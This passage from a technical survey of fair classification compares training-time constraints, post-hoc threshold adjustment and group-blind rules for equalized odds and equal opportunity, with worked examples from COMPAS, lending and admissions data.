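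The correction adds little error if the first step has left only small gaps between the groups' error rates. Suppose the two groups have false positive rates of 20 and 23 percent and false negative rates of 30 and 32 percent. Randomly changing some predictions can bring both groups to 23 and 32 percent. No rate rises by more than 3 points, so overall error rises by at most 3 points. In general, removing gaps of up to $\alpha$ lowers accuracy by at most $\alpha$. Correcting a classifier trained without any constraint can lower accuracy far more.

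To get within $e$ of the error of the best fair classifier of the chosen type, with a gap of at most $s$, the two steps need a number of records of the order of

$$\frac{1}{p_{\min}}\left(\frac{d}{e^2}+\frac{1}{s^2}\right).$$

The flexibility $d$ affects only the accuracy term. The fairness term is of the same order as the number of records needed just to detect a gap of $s$ in a finished classifier, so no procedure could do much better.

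The smallest cell determines how many records the procedure needs, because each error rate depends on one cell alone. More data on white non-reoffenders don't help estimate the false negative rate for black defendants. If the smallest cell shrinks from 10 percent of the population to 1 percent, the procedure needs ten times as many records, unless someone deliberately collects more from that cell.

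In the COMPAS data that Zafar and colleagues used, the smallest subgroup by race and outcome is white reoffenders, with about 820 people. A false negative rate near 40 percent, estimated from half of them, would have a 95 percent margin of error of almost 5 points, before adding the uncertainty in the other racial group's rate.

The second step looks up each person's group before making the final decision, so a group-blind classifier cannot use it unchanged. Fresh data can still reveal the remaining gap. One group-blind way to reduce it would be to give a random share of people the same fixed decision. For example, applying the trained classifier to a random 75 percent of people and flagging none of the rest reduces an 8-point gap in false positive or false negative rates to 6 points. But this gives up a quarter of the classifier's advantage over flagging nobody, and closing the gap completely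 would require giving everyone the same decision.

### A condition on correlations

Since equalized odds is so hard to impose exactly, Woodworth and colleagues also propose a weaker condition that involves only variances and covariances. A score $R$ satisfies equalized correlations if

$$\sigma_{RA}\,\sigma_Y^2=\sigma_{RY}\,\sigma_{YA},$$

where $\sigma_{RA}$ is the covariance between the score and the protected attribute $A$, and the other terms follow the same pattern for the label $Y$. The score may be correlated with the attribute, but only as much as one would expect from their separate correlations with the label. For a linear score, this is a single linear equation in the weights, so training with any convex loss is again an easy problem.

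If the features, attribute and label are jointly Gaussian, a linear score that satisfies this condition also satisfies equalized odds. Binary labels are never Gaussian, and with them the condition can hold even when equalized odds is far from satisfied. For example, if the two groups are equal in size and half of each has a positive label, the label is independent of the attribute and $\sigma_{YA}=0$. The condition then requires only that the groups have the same average score, much like the earlier covariance constraint for disparate impact.

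Suppose positives' scores average 3 and negatives' scores average −3 in one group, while the averages are 1 and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 2 around each average. Both groups average zero overall, so the condition holds. But if the scores are normally distributed and the threshold is zero, the false positive and false negative rates are both 7 percent in the first group and both 31 percent in the second.

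Under this condition, it also makes no difference whether fairness comes during or after training, at least for linear scores and squared loss. With all variables shifted to average zero, Woodworth and colleagues show that the best fair score is

$$R^\star=\hat R-\kappa\left(A-\hat R\,\frac{\sigma_{YA}}{\sigma_Y^2}\right),$$

where $\hat R$ is the best unconstrained score and $\kappa$ is a number that depends only on the variances and covariances of $\hat R$, $A$ and $Y$. An organisation could compute it from an existing score without retraining. However, the formula adds or subtracts points according to each person's group. A group-blind score needs the constraint during training, with the attribute left out of the features, and the equation is still linear in the weights that remain.

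## Adjusting thresholds after training

Hardt and colleagues proposed a post-hoc adjustment for organisations that cannot or do not want to retrain a working model. Setting it up requires past records of the model's output, each person's group and the true label. Applying it to a new person requires only the output and the group, although later researchers developed post-hoc methods that do not need the group.

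### Derived predictors

A derived predictor is a rule that depends only on the model's output and the protected attribute, plus possibly a random draw. Two people in the same group with the same model output therefore have the same chance of a "yes".

In the simplest case, the model outputs only yes or no, and a derived predictor consists of the same four probabilities as in the two-step method above, one for each combination of group and original decision. Keeping the original decisions leaves a group at its original point on the ROC plot, refusing everyone moves it to (0, 0), accepting everyone moves it to (1, 1), and reversing every decision moves it to the mirror image of its original point. By mixing these four options at random, a derived predictor can reach any point in the parallelogram they form, but none outside it.

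Equalized odds requires all groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the groups' parallelograms overlap. Both error rates are linear in the four probabilities, so a small linear program can find the common point with the lowest expected loss.

The COMPAS counts show what the solution can look like. If all mistakes are equally bad, the best common point is (0.38, 0.62).

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
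|---|---|---|
| Scored higher risk | flag 85% | flag all |
| Scored low risk | flag none | flag 19% |
| False positive rate, before and after | 45%, 38% | 23%, 38% |
| False negative rate, before and after | 28%, 38% | 48%, 38% |

The corrected rule randomly selects about 316 of the 2,174 black defendants whom the tool scored higher risk and relabels them low risk. It also randomly selects about 311 of the 1,600 white defendants scored low risk and relabels them higher risk. Overall error rises from 34.9 to 38.4 percent. The random selection is crude because the rule uses only the tool's "low" and "higher" labels, so it treats a white defendant who scored 4 the same as one who scored 1.

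### One ROC curve per group

With the full score, each group has an ROC curve instead of a single point. Choosing at random between two thresholds puts the group on the straight line between the two corresponding points of its curve. The group can therefore reach every point in the convex hull of its curve, which is the area between the diagonal and the curve after straight lines have bridged any dents.

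The rates that all groups can share are in the intersection of these areas. To choose among them, one minimizes the expected cost

$$c_{FP}\,p_0\,\text{FPR}+c_{FN}\,p_1\,(1-\text{TPR}),$$

where $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ are the costs of the two mistakes and $p_0$ and $p_1$ are the shares of people with negative and positive labels. (Hardt and colleagues' printed formula omits $p_0$ and $p_1$, but Cruz and Hardt include them.) Points with equal cost lie on a straight line with slope $c_{FP}\,p_0/(c_{FN}\,p_1)$. Sliding this line up and to the left until it is about to leave the intersection gives the cheapest point. If false positives become more costly, the line gets steeper and the cheapest point moves left, towards fewer false positives.

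Suppose a lender has two groups of equal size, and half of each group would repay. Within each group, the scores of people who would repay and people who would default follow separate bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1. The average score is 0 for people who would default in either group, 2 for people who would repay in group A, and 1 for people who would repay in group B. The lender considers approving someone who would default as bad as rejecting someone who would repay. Without a fairness condition, it would approve scores above 1 in group A and above 0.5 in group B. The false positive and false negative rates would both be 15.9 percent in group A and 30.9 percent in group B, for an overall error of 23.4 percent.

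Group B's curve is below group A's everywhere except at the two ends, so the intersection of the two areas is group B's area. The best common point is the one group B already had, with both error rates at 30.9 percent, and group A has to be moved down to that point. No single threshold can do this, because every threshold leaves group A on its own, higher curve. One solution is to refuse group A's applicants who score below −0.27, approve those who score above 2.27, and flip a fair coin for the 59 percent of the group in between.

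The same reasoning holds for any number of groups. At each false positive rate, the highest true positive rate that all groups can share is that of the group with the lowest curve. If the curves cross, different groups set this limit at different false positive rates. Where two curves cross, both groups can use fixed thresholds, but that point may be a poor compromise between false positives and false negatives.

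Tang and Zhang (2022), in *Attainability and Optimality*, give the exact conditions under which a classifier without random draws can satisfy equalized odds. Both decisions must occur in every group, and the feature combinations that get a "yes" must cover the same share of positives in every group and the same share of negatives. These conditions are rarely met by chance. In the earlier example with prior offences as the only feature, a fixed rule can give group A a false positive rate of 0, 46, 54 or 100 percent and group B a rate of 0, 20, 80 or 100 percent. The only fixed rules with equal rates therefore flag everyone or no one.

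### Two fixed thresholds for equal opportunity

Equal opportunity requires the groups to have the same true positive rate, but their false positive rates can differ. If the ROC curves are continuous, each group has a threshold that achieves any chosen true positive rate, with the lowest false positive rate possible for that group at that true positive rate. The lender therefore needs only one fixed threshold per group and doesn't have to randomize decisions.

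The lender still has to choose the true positive rate that both groups will share. Hardt and colleagues show that the total cost is a convex function of this rate, so a computer can find the minimum by comparing two trial values, discarding the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeating. In the lending example, the best thresholds are 1.21 for group A and 0.21 for group B. Both groups then have a false negative rate of 21 percent, while the false positive rates are 11 percent in group A and 42 percent in group B. The overall error is 24.0 percent, compared with 23.4 percent without the constraint and 30.9 percent under equalized odds. The lender can still use its more accurate scores for group A, but group B's defaulters get loans much more often than group A's.

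Continuity matters because equalizing even a single error rate can require randomized decisions when the score takes only a few values. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (Agarwal and Deshpande, 2022) gives an example with two groups of equal size. All members of the first group have identical features, and three quarters of them are positive. Half of the second group shares those features, and half of these members are positive. The other half of the second group is all negative.

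Agarwal and Deshpande use the example for equal selection rates, but it also works for equal false positive rates. The only fixed rules that equalize them accept everybody or nobody, and both are wrong half the time. Accepting a random third of the first group, and everyone in the second group who has the first group's features, gives both groups a false positive rate of one third and lowers the overall error to 41.7 percent. Without a fairness condition, no randomized rule is more accurate than the best fixed rule.

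### Slack and the linear program

Exact equality forces every group onto the same point. Cruz and Hardt let the groups have different points, $(x_s, y_s)$ for group $s$, as long as they are close together. With a slack of $\epsilon$, their problem is

$$\min\ c_{FP}\,p_0\sum_s w_{s|0}\,x_s+c_{FN}\,p_1\Big(1-\sum_s w_{s|1}\,y_s\Big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad (x_s,y_s)\in D_s,\qquad |x_s-x_t|\le\epsilon,\qquad |y_s-y_t|\le\epsilon\quad\text{for all groups } s,t.$$

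Here $D_s$ is the area that group $s$ can reach, and $w_{s|0}$ and $w_{s|1}$ are the group's shares of all negatives and all positives. A finite dataset gives each curve a finite number of corners, so $D_s$ is a polygon and the problem is a linear program, which standard solvers handle quickly. According to Cruz and Hardt, popular software packages offered only exact equality, so they released a package called error-parity that allows approximate equality.

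In the lending example, slack lets group A move back towards its own curve while group B stays where it is.

| Slack | Both error rates, group A | Share of group A decided by coin | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.9% | 59% | 30.9% |
| 5 points | 25.9% | 47% | 28.4% |
| 10 points | 20.9% | 32% | 25.9% |
| 15 points | 15.9% | none | 23.4% |

The lender needs the coin only while group A's point is below its curve. Here the curves are far apart, so the lender needs the coin until the slack reaches 15 points, when the fairness condition has no effect. In an example that Cruz and Hardt plot, the groups' curves are closer together, and a slack of 5 points is enough to put every group on the edge of its area. A point on a straight edge still mixes two neighbouring thresholds, but few people have scores between them if the score is fine-grained.

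Working with points on the plot also makes it possible to constrain false discovery rates, which neither the covariance method nor the reductions approach can do. For a group with base rate $\pi$, the share of flags that are correct is $\pi y/(\pi y+(1-\pi)x)$, which is not linear in $x$ and $y$. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, fix a target $q$ and require each group's share to be within half the slack of $q$. Multiplying both sides by the denominator makes this condition linear. They solve the linear program for a grid of targets and keep the best solution.

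On the COMPAS data, Jiang and Dobriban asked for gaps between groups of at most 5 points in selection rates, both error rates, and the share of flags that are correct. Accuracy fell from 68 to 61 percent, and even a rule tuned on the test data reached only 62 percent. A competing method that constrained only the two error rates kept accuracy at 67 percent, but the gap in the share of correct flags rose from 7 to 14 points, while Jiang and Dobriban's rule kept it at 7.

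### What a coin flip means for an individual

*Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds* (Small, Sokol and colleagues, 2023) examines how random thresholds affect individual loan applicants. In its credit data, white applicants with scores of 49.5 and 25 both have a 50 percent chance of a loan, although the one with 25 is 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 has no chance, despite being only 1.03 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Some black applicants have a 97.2 percent chance. The rule never gives a white applicant that chance, and it never gives a black applicant a 50 percent chance.

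They replace the flat probability between the thresholds with one that rises smoothly with the score, so a slightly better score always means slightly better odds. The group error rates stay equal because many different rules, all equally accurate, put a group at the same point below its curve.

*Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints* (Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan, 2025) helps explain this freedom. It shows that an optimal rule under such constraints adds a penalty to the cost of each decision and randomizes only between decisions whose adjusted costs are tied. In the lending example with 5 points of slack, the penalties exactly cancel the cost of group A's mistakes. Both decisions are therefore tied for everybody in group A, and optimality alone does not determine who should get a random decision. Hardt and colleagues chose the range with the fewest people in their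 own credit example, and Jiang and Dobriban chose the rule that changes the fewest decisions.

Random decisions also raise practical problems. Agarwal and Deshpande note that the same person can get different answers on different days. An applicant with a 50 percent chance of approval who can apply three times has an 87.5 percent chance of being approved at least once, so the error rates in practice would differ from those the lender calculated. Tang and Zhang worry that people will misuse a randomized system in ways that make it deterministic again, so that it generally fails its own fairness standard. Zhang and colleagues, whose method for many classes has a post-hoc version, suggest deliberately removing the randomness by picking the class with the highest probability, and accept that this may reduce accuracy somewhat or violate the fairness condition slightly. Their rule is nearly deterministic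 to begin with. Rounding would do much more damage in the lending example, where more than half of group A gets a random decision.

### Why the score can be enough

Ignoring the features once the score exists sounds wasteful. Hardt and colleagues prove that it costs nothing if the score is Bayes-optimal, meaning that it equals the true probability of a positive label given the features and the protected attribute. Take any classifier $f(x,a)$ with equalized odds, however complicated. A derived predictor can imitate it in three steps:

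1. Look up the new person's score $r$ and group $a$.
2. Draw at random the features $x'$ of somebody in the same group with the same score.
3. Give the new person the decision $f(x',a)$.

Everyone in the group with score $r$ has the same probability of a positive label, so any further differences in their features don't help predict the label. Swapping the features of one such person for another's therefore leaves the expected loss and every group's error rates unchanged. So for every classifier with equalized odds, some derived predictor does equally well, and the best derived predictor with equalized odds is the best of all classifiers with equalized odds. The argument also applies to equal opportunity and any other condition that depends only on decisions, groups and labels.

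Real scores only approximate the true probabilities. For a loss between 0 and 1, Hardt and colleagues show that an imperfect score still yields a classifier with equalized odds that satisfies

$$\text{expected loss}\ \le\ \text{lowest possible expected loss}+2\sqrt2\,d.$$

"Lowest possible" here means the lowest for any classifier with equalized odds. Among people in one group with the same true label, the real score puts some share above a given threshold, and the Bayes-optimal score may put a different share above it. The largest difference between these two shares, across all groups, labels and thresholds, is $d$. If $d$ is 0.01, the extra loss is at most 2.8 percentage points.

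The two scores can meet the requirement while disagreeing about individuals, as long as the shares match. But $d$ is a maximum over groups, so a score that is excellent for most people but bad for one small group gets a poor guarantee. Nobody can compute $d$, because that would require the true probabilities. The theorem also compares only classifiers with equalized odds, and the best of them may still be much less accurate than the original model, as in the lending example.

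### An example where correcting hard labels fails

Woodworth and colleagues argue that correcting a classifier after training can fail badly, and that fairness has to be part of training. In their main example, half of all people have a positive label. The protected attribute and the only feature are both binary predictors of the label. With an error parameter of 0.1, the attribute matches the label 90 percent of the time and the feature matches it 80 percent of the time. The two are independent given the label.

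The most accurate classifier predicts whatever the attribute indicates and ignores the feature. It is right 90 percent of the time, but it accepts everyone in one group and no one in the other. On the ROC plot, one group is at (1, 1) and the other at (0, 0). Both parallelograms shrink to the diagonal, so every derived predictor with equalized odds accepts people at random, at the same rate in both groups, and is right 50 percent of the time. A training constraint would instead produce the classifier that follows the feature, which has false positive and false negative rates of 20 percent in both groups and so an accuracy of 80 percent.

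The failure depends entirely on rounding the output to a yes or no, so it is not the decisive case for training constraints that it appears to be. Because the feature and the attribute are independent given the label, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities that rounding discards. For instance, in the group whose attribute indicates a positive label, someone whose feature indicates a negative one is positive with probability $0.9\cdot0.2/(0.9\cdot0.2+0.1\cdot0.8)$, or 69 percent.

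| Attribute indicates | Feature indicates | Share of people | Probability of a positive label | Rounded label | Decision with group thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | positive | 37% | 97% | yes | yes |
| Positive | negative | 13% | 69% | yes | no |
| Negative | positive | 13% | 31% | no | yes |
| Negative | negative | 37% | 3% | no | no |

A threshold of 80 percent for the first group and 20 percent for the second gives the decisions in the last column. These decisions match the feature, so they are 80 percent accurate, with equal error rates and without coin flips. No classifier with equalized odds can do better, because both groups' ROC curves have their only useful corner at this point. The rule uses the attribute only to cancel its effect on the score.

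So the 30 points of accuracy were lost when scores of 97 percent and 69 percent both became "yes". Woodworth and colleagues say that correction is optimal if the model is unrestricted and training minimizes a strictly convex loss, such as squared error. Their example instead minimizes the number of mistakes, and they show that the hinge loss gives the same result. Minimizing either only requires the model to put each score on the right side of the threshold, while squared error and the logistic loss are lowest when the probabilities are right. Anyone who plans to adjust thresholds later should train with a loss of the latter kind and keep the scores.

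Tang and Zhang prove a general version of the result for hard labels. Once a model has given each person only a yes or no, the correction must treat all members of a group with the same label alike, whatever their features. They show that this is equivalent to training under the fairness constraint plus others that fairness does not require. Correcting hard labels can therefore never do better than ideal training with the fairness constraint, and often does worse. They add that this does not contradict Hardt and colleagues' theorem, because a score carries more information about the true label than a yes or no does.

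Another of their theorems is too broad as worded. They claim that a useful predictor with equalized odds can be derived from any informative binary classifier. Woodworth and colleagues' example is a counterexample, because its rounded labels are 90 percent accurate overall but constant within each group. The theorem holds if the labels are better than chance in every group.

### When the model itself is too simple

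Keeping the scores does not help if training never put the necessary information into them. Woodworth and colleagues show this with the same data and a restricted linear model,

$$w_1\cdot\text{feature}+w_2\cdot\text{attribute}+b,$$

which minimizes squared error. Its two weights may not add up to more than 0.3 in absolute value when the error parameter is 0.1. Limits like this are common in practice as a way to prevent overfitting.

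The attribute is a better predictor than the feature, so the best model puts the whole allowance on the attribute. It gives everyone in one group a score of 0.65 and everyone in the other 0.35. Because everyone in a group has the same score, thresholds cannot distinguish between them, and the best correction gives everybody 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. Training with the fairness constraint would put the allowance on the feature instead. The squared error would then be 0.1825, and a threshold of 0.5 would classify 80 percent of people correctly. (Woodworth and colleagues' printed bound is 0.2425 because the last term has the wrong sign, but it is still a valid upper bound.) Correction also does worse if the model may use only one input, with an error of 0.25, compared with at most 0.16 for constrained training.

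This example counts against post-hoc adjustment, but only when the weights are tightly limited. Once the limit exceeds about 0.385, the feature gets a positive weight. Any positive weight, however small, gives people in the same group different scores, and group thresholds can then recover the full 80 percent. With no limit, ordinary linear regression gives the feature a weight of 0.28 and the attribute a weight of 0.67.

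Real models rarely ignore a useful feature completely, but they may still rank people poorly within a group. For example, a simple model may fit the largest group and apply the same weights to everyone else. Adjusting thresholds only changes where the ranking is cut, and randomizing decisions only makes them follow the ranking less closely. Either a training constraint or a more flexible model can change the ranking itself. Cruz and Hardt found no sign of Woodworth and colleagues' counterexamples in the survey data they tested, and suggest that methods such as gradient boosting come close to the Bayes-optimal score on tabular data. They did not test images or text.

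## Classifiers that never see the protected attribute

When an organisation does not know a new person's group, or is not allowed to use it, its classifier must close the gap in error rates using only the other features. It can do this only to the extent that those features help predict group membership. Most of the arguments for and against group-blind rules concern how the rules use that information.

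### The best group-blind rule

Suppose the fairness criterion is equal opportunity, with $A=1$ for one group and $A=0$ for the other. Let $p(x)=P(Y=1\mid x)$ be the probability that someone with features $x$ has a positive label, and $f(x)$ the probability that the classifier accepts them. Accepting is correct with probability $p(x)$ and refusing with probability $1-p(x)$, so accepting instead of refusing changes the chance of a correct decision by $2p(x)-1$. Overall accuracy is therefore a constant plus $E[f(X)(2p(X)-1)]$.

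The gap between the groups' true positive rates has the same form. It equals $E[f(X)\,w(X)]$, where

$$w(x)=\frac{P(Y=1,A=1\mid x)}{P(Y=1,A=1)}-\frac{P(Y=1,A=0\mid x)}{P(Y=1,A=0)}.$$

The weight $w(x)$ is positive if accepting people with features $x$ raises the true positive rate of group 1 more than that of group 0. Every kind of applicant thus has a benefit, $2p(x)-1$, and an effect on the gap, $w(x)$. If group 1 starts with the higher true positive rate, the most accurate rule with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ accepts $x$ when

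$$2p(x)-1>\lambda\,w(x),$$

with the multiplier $\lambda\ge0$ just large enough to bring the gap down to $\epsilon$.

To see why no other rule does better, call this rule $f^*$ and let $f$ be any group-blind rule that satisfies the constraint. Then

$$E[f(2p-1)]=E[f(2p-1-\lambda w)]+\lambda E[fw]\le E[f^*(2p-1-\lambda w)]+\lambda\epsilon=E[f^*(2p-1)].$$

The inequality holds because $f^*$ accepts exactly the people for whom $2p-1-\lambda w$ is positive and the gap of $f$ is at most $\epsilon$. In *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024) derive the rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which gives the most powerful statistical test with a given rate of false alarms. For equal false positive rates, $Y=0$ replaces $Y=1$ throughout $w$. Equalized odds needs both weights, each with its own multiplier.

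### A threshold that depends on the other features

Suppose a lender has 900 applicants in each group. In both groups, applicants with a strong credit record repay 80 percent of the time and those with a fair record repay 40 percent of the time. Half of group 1 and a fifth of group 0 have strong records. Two thirds of group 1 live in the north of the city, and two thirds of group 0 live in the south. Neighbourhood does not affect repayment.

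Approving only the strong records gives false negative rates of 33 percent in group 1 and 67 percent in group 0. With $\lambda=0.25$, the optimal group-blind rule is as follows.

| Record and neighbourhood | Applicants, group 1 / group 0 | Chance of repaying | Share of repayers in group 1 | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, north | 300 / 60 | 80% | 83% | 68% | approve |
| Strong, south | 150 / 120 | 80% | 56% | 50% | approve |
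| Fair, north | 300 / 240 | 40% | 56% | 50% | refuse |
| Fair, south | 150 / 480 | 40% | 24% | 39% | approve |

Both false negative rates are now 22 percent, but the lender approves people with fair records only if they live in the south. The change benefits 150 members of group 1 but not 240 members of group 0 with the same record. The lender would refuse those 240 even if they were slightly more likely to repay than the southerners.

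The thresholds in the table come from rearranging the rule. Let $q(x)$ be the share of group 1 among people who have features $x$ and a positive label. If the lender knew each applicant's group, $q$ would be 1 or 0, and the rule would reduce to one threshold per group, $t_1$ or $t_0$. With $q$ in between, the threshold satisfies

$$\frac{1}{t(x)}=\frac{q(x)}{t_1}+\frac{1-q(x)}{t_0}.$$

At this multiplier, $t_1$ is 86 percent and $t_0$ is 33 percent. Someone who looks like a typical repayer from group 0 gets a threshold close to 33 percent, even if they belong to group 1.

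How accurate the lender can be depends on what the rule may use. Without a fairness condition, the error rate is 33 percent.

| Inputs | Lowest error with equal false negative rates |
|---|---|
| Record only | 46% |
| Record and neighbourhood | 40% |
| Record and group | 37% |

If the lender uses only the record, it has to approve strong and fair records at the same rate, and it does best by approving everybody. Adding neighbourhood reduces the error by 6 points because it helps predict the group, even though it doesn't help predict repayment. If the lender can use the record and the group itself, it approves all the strong records and a random half of group 0's fair ones.

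If the features determine group membership completely, a group-blind rule can reproduce any group-aware one, as in the earlier calculation where a few hundred weak correlates were enough to identify the group. If the features reveal nothing about group membership among people with positive labels, then $w(x)=0$ for everyone, and every group-blind rule already satisfies equal opportunity. The losses in accuracy occur between these extremes, particularly when the only features that reveal the group also predict the label, as the record does in this example.

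### Inferring the group after training

Nothing in the formula requires a fairness constraint during training. An organisation can estimate the probabilities with ordinary models and apply the rule afterwards:

1. Train a model on past records to predict each combination of group and label from the features.
2. Compute $p(x)$ and $w(x)$ from its output.
3. On further records, raise $\lambda$ until the gap is within the slack.
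4. For a new person, compute both quantities from the features alone and apply the rule.

A post-hoc adjustment can therefore be group-blind too. It still needs the protected attribute for steps 1 and 3, much as a training constraint does. It also explicitly guesses each new person's group, which a constrained model does only implicitly, if at all.

If the probabilities are exact, step 3 can find the right $\lambda$ by repeatedly halving an interval, because Zeng and colleagues prove that the signed gap never rises as $\lambda$ increases. With estimated probabilities the gap may sometimes rise, so trying a grid of values is safer.

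*A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) extends the approach to any number of classes and to overlapping groups. Its method, LinearPost, adds a penalty to the estimated loss of each possible decision. The penalty is a weighted sum of the person's predicted group memberships, and a linear program finds the weights. For error-rate conditions, the method treats each combination of group and true label as a separate group, so the model has to predict the two jointly. The linear program can run on records without labels or group memberships because it uses the model's predictions instead.

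Because of this substitution, the program equalizes predicted error rates, and the true ones may differ. Xian and Zhao show that the true gap stays within the slack if the group predictions are multicalibrated, meaning that among people who get the same set of predictions, the predicted share of each group matches the actual share. A model can meet this condition and still be poor at telling the groups apart, which reduces the classifier's accuracy without making its error rates unequal.

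Yang and colleagues derive the same kind of rule for several protected attributes. It shifts each person's threshold by a weighted sum of the probabilities that they belong to each combination of attributes and label. With four race categories, two sex categories and a binary label, an equalized-odds rule needs sixteen probabilities per person, some for very small groups.

*Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) estimates the same probabilities but chooses $\lambda$ by counting actual errors in each group, and it aims for a gap somewhat below the permitted one. In 100 simulated runs with a permitted gap of 8 percentage points in true positive rates, the average gap was 4.3 points and the 95th percentile was 9.1. Under Zeng and colleagues' rule, which estimates the gap from the predicted $w(x)$, the average was 9.7 points and the 95th percentile was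 20.2.

Hou and Zhang also prove that, for any data distribution, their method keeps the gap within the limit with high probability. The constants make this guarantee unusable in practice. With a permitted gap of 10 points and a 5 percent chance of failure, their formula requires about 57 million people with positive labels in each group. Their experiments use a much smaller safety margin, so the good results there are evidence for the method, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

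### What blindness costs

A group-blind classifier can lose accuracy in two ways. The best group-blind rule may be worse than the best group-aware one, as in the lending example (40 versus 37 percent). A classifier learned from limited data may also fall further short of the best rule of its kind. Hou and Zhang's theorems are about the second loss, which they call excess risk.

Their explanation is based on the size of the multiplier $\lambda$. When the rule can use the group, $\lambda$ for equal opportunity never exceeds 1, however small the slack, but it can be as large as about $1/\epsilon$ when the rule cannot. If the features are weak predictors of group membership, changing one person's decision hardly changes the gap, so the rule has to give $w(x)$ a very large weight, which also multiplies any error in estimating $w(x)$. The lending example shows this on a small scale, since the group-aware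 rule needs a multiplier of 0.12 and the group-blind rule needs at least 0.21.

Hou and Zhang prove that no algorithm can avoid the problem in the worst case. Suppose it has $N$ records with $d$ features and must keep the gap within $\epsilon$ with high probability on every distribution they allow. For some of these distributions, its expected excess error is then at least of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon\sqrt N}+\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}\right)^{1+\gamma}$$

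plus a term for the difficulty of estimating $p(x)$, until the total reaches a constant. Here $\beta$ measures how smoothly group membership varies with the features among people with positive labels, and $\gamma$ is larger when fewer people are near the decision boundary. The corresponding lower bound for group-aware classifiers has only the term for $p(x)$, without the factor $1/\epsilon$.

The second term reaches a constant when the slack $\epsilon$ is about $N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$, and below that value more careful modelling cannot guarantee useful predictions. With five features and $\beta=1$, the exponent is 1/7, so halving the smallest workable slack requires 128 times as many records. Xian and Zhao had found a similar dependence on $1/\epsilon$ for their own method.

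Hou and Zhang's main simulation has five features, 1,000 training records and another 1,000 for setting the multiplier. The constraint is equal opportunity.

| Permitted gap | Group-blind error, learned / best possible | Group-aware error, learned / best possible |
|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 25.3% / 21.7% | 17.0% / 15.5% |
| 14 points | 28.6% / 23.5% | 17.5% / 15.7% |
| 8 points | 31.2% / 26.3% | 18.3% / 16.1% |

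Tightening the limit from 20 to 8 points adds 5.9 points of error to the learned group-blind classifier and 1.3 to the group-aware one. Of the 5.9 points, 4.6 are an increase in the error of the best possible group-blind rule. Excess error, the subject of the theorem, rises only from 3.6 to 4.9 points, and some of that is due to the safety margin. The simulation is therefore better evidence for the loss in the best possible rule than for the loss from excess error. Part of the difference between the two columns is unrelated to fairness, because the group helps predict the label in these data, which gives the group-aware classifier an advantage.

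On the Adult census data, with sex as the protected attribute, withholding that attribute did not noticeably reduce accuracy. With permitted gaps from 4 to 10 points, the group-blind and group-aware classifiers both had error rates of 15.0 or 15.1 percent. The classifiers needed little correction, since the average gap was only about 9 points when the limit was loose. The dataset also has a relationship column whose values include "husband" and "wife", so a model can usually infer sex without a column for it.

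Xian and Zhao compared group-aware and group-blind classifiers under equal opportunity and equalized odds on several datasets, including COMPAS. The group-aware models were generally more accurate, and in most cases adjusting them achieved smaller gaps between groups.

### Hair length as a stand-in for sex

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley wrote the best-known critique of group-blind fairness methods, *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2018). They argue that such methods discriminate indirectly through proxies, reorder people within a group for irrelevant reasons, and achieve a worse balance of accuracy and equality than group-specific thresholds.

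Their main theorem compares group-blind and group-aware rules that have the same acceptance rates. Suppose a group-blind rule accepts 30 percent of men and 25 percent of women. A group-aware rule can accept the same share of each group but choose the men and women with the highest probability of a positive label. This group-aware rule is at least as accurate as the group-blind rule, and strictly more accurate unless the two make the same decisions. The theorem assumes that the true probabilities are known.

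The first experiment simulates hiring with 2,000 candidates. Past employers hired on work experience alone, and men average 11 years of experience against 5 for women. Women also have longer hair, which never affected hiring. (The printed formulas give the longer hair to the more experienced group, presumably by mistake.) Lipton and colleagues trained a classifier on experience and hair length, using Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint on acceptance rates. The classifier nearly equalized hiring rates by favouring long hair. Several women with at least 12 years of experience lost their offers because their hair was short, and some long-haired men with too little experience gained offers.

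The second experiment used about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science, half of them held back for testing. Men and women had similar admission rates, so Lipton and colleagues created a bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features, such as country and research interests, predicted sex only weakly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.59.

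The constraint nevertheless used that information. It changed 43 applicants from admitted to rejected, including 5 women whose other features resembled those of male applicants. Many of the newly admitted applicants were men whose features resembled those of female applicants.

The constraint raised women's admission rate from 71.4 to 77.6 percent of men's and could not raise it further. Group-specific thresholds did only slightly better at the same accuracy, reaching 78.3 percent. Their main advantage was that they could raise the figure to about 100 percent while losing less than one more percentage point of accuracy.

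Lipton and colleagues then compared the methods on five public datasets. The ratio in the table is the protected group's acceptance rate as a percentage of the other group's, so 100 percent means equal rates.

| Dataset, protected attribute | No constraint, ratio / accuracy | Covariance constraint, ratio / accuracy | Group thresholds at the constrained accuracy, ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, sex | 31% / 0.85 | 29% / 0.85 | 53% |
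| Marketing, marital status | 82% / 0.89 | 102% / 0.89 | 100% |
| Credit, sex | 88% / 0.82 | 85% / 0.74 | 100% |
| Employee attrition, marital status | 65% / 0.87 | 69% / 0.86 | 100% |
| Customer attrition, marital status | 49% / 0.80 | 84% / 0.79 | 100% |

These results reflect both the effect of blindness and the faults of one method. On the income data the constraint slightly lowered the ratio, and on the credit data it lowered both the ratio and the accuracy. An optimal group-blind rule would produce neither result. Lohaus and colleagues found that the covariance is a loose substitute for the gap in acceptance rates, and Lipton and colleagues themselves call the method approximate. A fairer test of blindness would compare group thresholds with the best group-blind rule.

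### How much carries over to equal error rates

All of these experiments constrain acceptance rates. Lipton and colleagues say that their results do not directly apply to other criteria, such as equal opportunity. However, one of their corollaries shows that the most accurate rule with equal false positive rates uses a separate threshold for each group, like the rule for equal opportunity described earlier.

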